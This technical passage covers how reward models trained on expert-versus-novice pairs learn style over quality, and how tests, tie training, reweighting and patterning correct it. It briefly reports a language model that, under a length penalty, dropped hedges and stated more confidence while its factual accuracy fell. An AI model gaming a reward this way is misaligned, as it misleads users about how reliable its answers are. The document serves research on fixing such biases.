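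With expert and novice texts, a developer could train the style classifier on the original pairs and test it before and after paraphrasing. If its accuracy falls from 90% to 55%, the paraphrases have removed most of the style that it used. Any accuracy the reward model keeps must then come mostly from something else, such as content. (A classifier that scores 90% shows that the shortcut exists, and the other tests show whether the reward model uses it.)

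### Exchanging style and content

The most informative test puts each author's content into both styles. For the pupil who answered 2/5, the four replies might be:

| | Teacher's style | Novice's style |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher's content | "Is 2/5 more or less than the half you started with?" | "Good try! Check if 2/5 is more or less than 1/2." |
| Novice's content | "What do you notice when you look over your work?" | "Good try, double check your work." |

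Write r(T, N) for the score of the teacher's content in the novice's style, and name the other three in the same way. Then

effect of content = ½[r(T, T) − r(N, T)] + ½[r(T, N) − r(N, N)]

effect of style = ½[r(T, T) − r(T, N)] + ½[r(N, T) − r(N, N)].

With the reward 0.5q + 2s and average authors, the effect of content is 0.25 and the effect of style is 4. The reward model would therefore score the empty advice in the teacher's style higher than the useful hint in the novice's style.

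All four texts should be rewrites, including the two that keep their original style, because traces of rewriting could otherwise affect the reward model's scores. Blind judges must then compare the two versions of each author's reply to confirm that the content is unchanged. They may find that the teacher's style helps, perhaps because a question makes the pupil think. In that case the reward model should also score that style higher, and the developer can check whether it favours the style more strongly than the judges do.

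RM-Bench, an existing benchmark for reward models, has a similar structure. *Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) explains that the benchmark contains right and wrong answers in three styles: short, detailed, and detailed with formatting. On "Easy" pairs the right answer has the more elaborate style, on "Normal" pairs the styles match, and on "Hard" pairs the wrong answer has the more elaborate style. A reward model that ignored style would do equally well on all three. Wang, Donoway and Murfet trained a reward model on ordinary preference data, and it scored 88% on Easy pairs, 71% on Normal pairs and 42% on Hard pairs.

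### Relabelling, dropping and matching pairs

If the tests show that a reward model relies on authorship markers, the developer can change the training data. None of the correction experiments described here used credential-based labels, so their results apply to expert-novice pairs only by analogy.

The most direct remedy is to have people judge some pairs without knowing who wrote the responses, and add those pairs to the training data. Under the earlier straight-line approximation, and assuming the judges are always right, within-group accuracy in the two-feature example rises from 58% to 63% if judged within-group pairs make up a tenth of the data, and to 82% if they make up half.

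Judges who read pairs of expert and novice texts will find some in which the novice's text is better. Dropping these pairs removes the incorrect labels but also the most useful examples. The expert wins every remaining pair, so a reward model that uses only style still predicts 92% of the labels correctly. If the developer instead keeps the pairs and marks the novice's text as chosen, that figure falls to 62%, and learning quality can improve the model's accuracy far more.

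Developers can also pair texts of similar length and format, so that neither feature predicts the label. This works for the matched features, but it can make the labels less accurate. If quality and style have a correlation of 0.5 within each group, a novice who writes in an expert's style is unusually good for a novice. In that case, the expert's text is better in only 34% of pairs with equal style, compared with 64% of all pairs. A developer who matches texts therefore has to measure the label error rate again after matching.

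Another option is to edit one text instead of pairing texts by two authors. A teacher could improve the hint in a novice's reply while keeping the novice's wording, or damage the hint in another teacher's reply. The two versions then share most of their style, and the label depends on the change. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* uses a language model to identify the qualities that make an answer good, then edits answers along those qualities. Training reward models with the edited answers raised their average accuracy on RewardBench, a general benchmark, by up to 5.4%. The editor still has to change only what makes the reply better or worse, because an expert who rewrites freely will add the same markers that separate texts would have.

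### Training on ties

Tie training adds pairs of equally good texts that differ in style and marks one of them as chosen at random. If the reward model's scores for the two texts differ by m, the average loss over the two possible labels is

−½ log σ(m) − ½ log σ(−m).

The average loss is lowest, at 0.69, when m = 0. Suppose two equally good texts differ by 2 in style and the reward model gives style a weight of 2. Then m = 4 and the average loss is 2.02. If the random label favours the text in the expert style, the loss is close to zero and training changes little. If it favours the other text, the loss is large and training lowers the weight on style considerably. The weight on quality doesn't change in either case, because the texts are equally good.

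The labels on tied pairs have to be random. A rule that always marked the expert's text as chosen would train the reward model to prefer the expert's style, even though the two texts are equally good.

The straight-line approximation shows how this changes the two-feature example, if the ties differ in style as much as the cross-group pairs do.

| Ties as a share of the data | Weight on quality relative to style | Picks the better text in within-group pairs |
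|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 58% |
| 30% | 0.57 | 67% |
| 50% | 1 | 75% |
| 70% | 2 | 85% |

Ties give the reward model no evidence that higher quality should score higher, so some cross-group pairs have to remain in the data. For the same reason, ties help less here than an equal number of accurately judged within-group pairs.

Moya and colleagues, who showed in Theorem 4.1 why spurious features gain weight, tested ties on the model that had learned to choose hotels partly by irrelevant features such as lobby size. Adding ties raised accuracy from 74% to 83% when those features were no longer correlated with a hotel's value, and from 64% to 87% when the correlation was reversed. Accuracy on cases like those in training stayed at 92%. In their small neural network, where adding ordinary pairs hadn't helped, ties raised accuracy on reversed cases from about 25% to about 70%.

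In these artificial tasks, the researchers knew each option's value, so they could construct ties. Moya and colleagues found that near-ties also work, but they leave open how to produce ties on a large scale. They suggest changing the marker that causes the trouble if the developer knows which one it is, and otherwise changing several plausible markers while keeping the content. The rewrites from the two-by-two test could serve as ties once judges confirm that the two versions of a reply are equally good.

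### Who can say that two texts are equally good

Finding pairs that tie in quality requires someone who can judge quality, and labeling by credential was supposed to make such judgments unnecessary. A developer who can't tell which of two medical answers is better also can't tell whether they are equally good. If a modest number of ties is enough, finding them takes less work than judging every pair, but experts still have to read the texts.

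The reward model also learns the judges' biases. Suppose a judge values one standard deviation of style as much as k standard deviations of quality, and calls two texts equal when one text's advantage in style offsets the other's advantage in quality. In these ties, the difference in quality is −k times the difference in style. The reward model gives both texts the same score only if its weight on style is k times its weight on quality, so training on them moves the weights towards the judge's ratio. With k = 0.2, that would still be a large improvement on a reward model that gives style four times as much weight as quality.

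Judges who make random mistakes will mark some pairs of unequal quality as ties, and the random labels on those pairs reduce the reward model's weight on quality too.

### Choosing which ties to use

Training on a tie changes nothing if the reward model already gives both texts the same score. Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Tie Learning*, therefore train a model on the ordinary pairs first, score a pool of candidate ties, and use those with the largest score gaps. They prove that, under certain assumptions about how the ties differ, this rule is expected to reduce reliance on spurious features at the start of training at least as much as any other rule based only on these gaps.

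On a version of the hotel task with the relationship reversed, accuracy was 92.1% with 500 ties selected this way and 74.6% with 500 random ties. Another experiment used pairs of safe and unsafe answers with added emojis. The safe answer was always the preferred one, and it usually had more emojis than the unsafe answer in training but fewer in the test. Accuracy was 68.4% with selected ties and 59.3% with random ones.

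The method assumes that every candidate pair is a tie, but human judges can miss real differences in quality. A large gap in the reward model's scores may reflect a difference they missed, and the rule would select those pairs. Developers could have a second judge check the selected ties, which would take far less time than checking the whole pool.

### Giving some pairs less weight

Other methods keep the existing pairs but change how much each one counts. In *DynaCF*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) wrote rules that change a chosen text's formatting, wordiness or tone, but not its content. During training, they measure how much each change alters the gap between the scores of the chosen and rejected texts. They give less weight to pairs whose gap changes a lot or whose scores switch order, but never less than a tenth of the normal weight.

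Liu and colleagues trained two reward models on ordinary preference data. Accuracy on RM-Bench's Hard pairs rose from 41.3% to 50.0% for the smaller model and from 49.8% to 54.4% for the larger one. When they instead set the weights only once, before training, the smaller model's accuracy fell to 38.5%, probably because it hadn't yet developed the biases that the weights were meant to correct.

DynaCF edits only the chosen texts. When labels are based on credentials, experts wrote all of those texts, so DynaCF could easily miss a marker like "Good try", which appears mostly in the novices' replies. It would have to edit the rejected texts too to find such markers.

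Wang and colleagues use a method called patterning, which needs a benchmark that exposes the bias but doesn't require anyone to name the markers. They sampled many slightly altered copies of a trained reward model that still fitted the training data well. They then measured whether each training pair's loss rose and fell across these copies together with the loss on RM-Bench's Easy, Normal and Hard pairs. If a training pair's loss moves with the Hard loss, giving that pair more weight should make the reward model better on Hard pairs. They call this predicted response a susceptibility. They used the susceptibilities to calculate weights for all the training pairs that together should lower the Hard loss and raise the Easy loss, and then trained the reward model again. About 5% of the weights were negative, and they swapped the labels on those pairs.

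| Training | Easy | Normal | Hard | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original weights | 87.6% | 70.6% | 42.4% | 77.4% |
| New weights, three targets | 73.6% | 69.1% | 56.6% | 76.0% |
| New weights, separate targets for each subject | 82.0% | 71.2% | 52.6% | 73.1% |

With three targets, the Hard score on RM-Bench rose by 14.2 points, but the Easy score fell by almost as much, and overall accuracy stayed about the same. Because the researchers used RM-Bench both to set the targets and to measure the result, scores on a separate benchmark, RewardBench 2, are a better guide to general quality. Those scores fell in both cases, even though the researchers had also consulted them when choosing the targets.

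As a side effect, accuracy on Easy pairs fell from 96% to 52% for harmless requests that a model should answer. Wang and colleagues traced most of the drop to 2,112 training pairs in which a full answer beats a short refusal. The method had given these pairs little weight, partly because the full answers were so much longer than the refusals. Restoring their normal weight recovered about two thirds of the lost accuracy.

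One part of the training data does have source labels. A model trained to follow instructions wrote the chosen texts, and a model without that training wrote the rejected ones. When patterning used separate targets for each subject, it gave these pairs less weight than average, although the texts looked reasonable and the pairs mostly helped the reward model. The improvement was larger on Easy pairs than on Normal or Hard ones, as one would expect from labels that teach quality and style together.

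A developer could apply patterning to expert-novice pairs by using the two-by-two rewrites as the benchmark. The calculation takes a lot of computing time, about 2,000 hours on high-end graphics processors for a reward model with 9 billion parameters. The same weights worked well for smaller and larger models in the same family, but much less well for a model from another family.

### Removing one bias can strengthen another

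One objection to all these corrections is that a reward model can use many markers to recognise experts. Suppose experts lead novices by 2 standard deviations on each of two markers, such as long words and citations, which have a correlation of 0.5 within each group. The best reward for recognising experts gives each marker a weight of 1.33. If a developer removes the first marker from every text and retrains the reward model, the weight on the second rises to 2.

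Lamparth and colleagues call this kind of shift reward bias substitution. For example, their length penalty made their language model overconfident. Average answer length fell from 204 to 170 tokens, while stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84 and accuracy on open factual questions fell from 56% to 41%. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change, so a developer who checked only those would have missed the damage. Confidence probably rose because the model can shorten its answers by leaving out hedges.

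They also tested a published method for removing length bias on five reward models. Across all prompts, it reduced the average strength of the correlation between length and reward from 0.32 to 0.04. But among answers to the same prompt, the four newer models now favoured shorter ones, and three of them had a stronger length bias than before. Best-of-n sampling selects among answers to the same prompt, so the overall correlation was a misleading guide to how the reward would work in use.

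The problem may be common, but nobody has measured its frequency. Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published works on correcting such biases. Quality fell in at least one setting in five of them, including two that the surveyors re-tested themselves. None of the 30 reported enough to show that it had removed one bias without strengthening another.

Tie training has the same weakness if the ties differ in only one marker. Ties that differ in the whole style, as the two-by-two rewrites do, reduce the weight on many markers, including some that nobody has named. But they can't reduce the weight on a marker that the rewriting leaves unchanged, such as which topics an expert chooses to mention.

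A developer must therefore test the correction by optimising against the corrected reward model, with best-of-n sampling or a short training run. Lamparth and colleagues recommend using at least two language models of different origins and measuring length, confidence and sycophancy as well as correctness. For expert and novice data, the developer should also measure jargon, citations and any other marker that differed between the groups, and blind judges should compare outputs from before and after the correction. A clean result rules out substitution only among the measured features.
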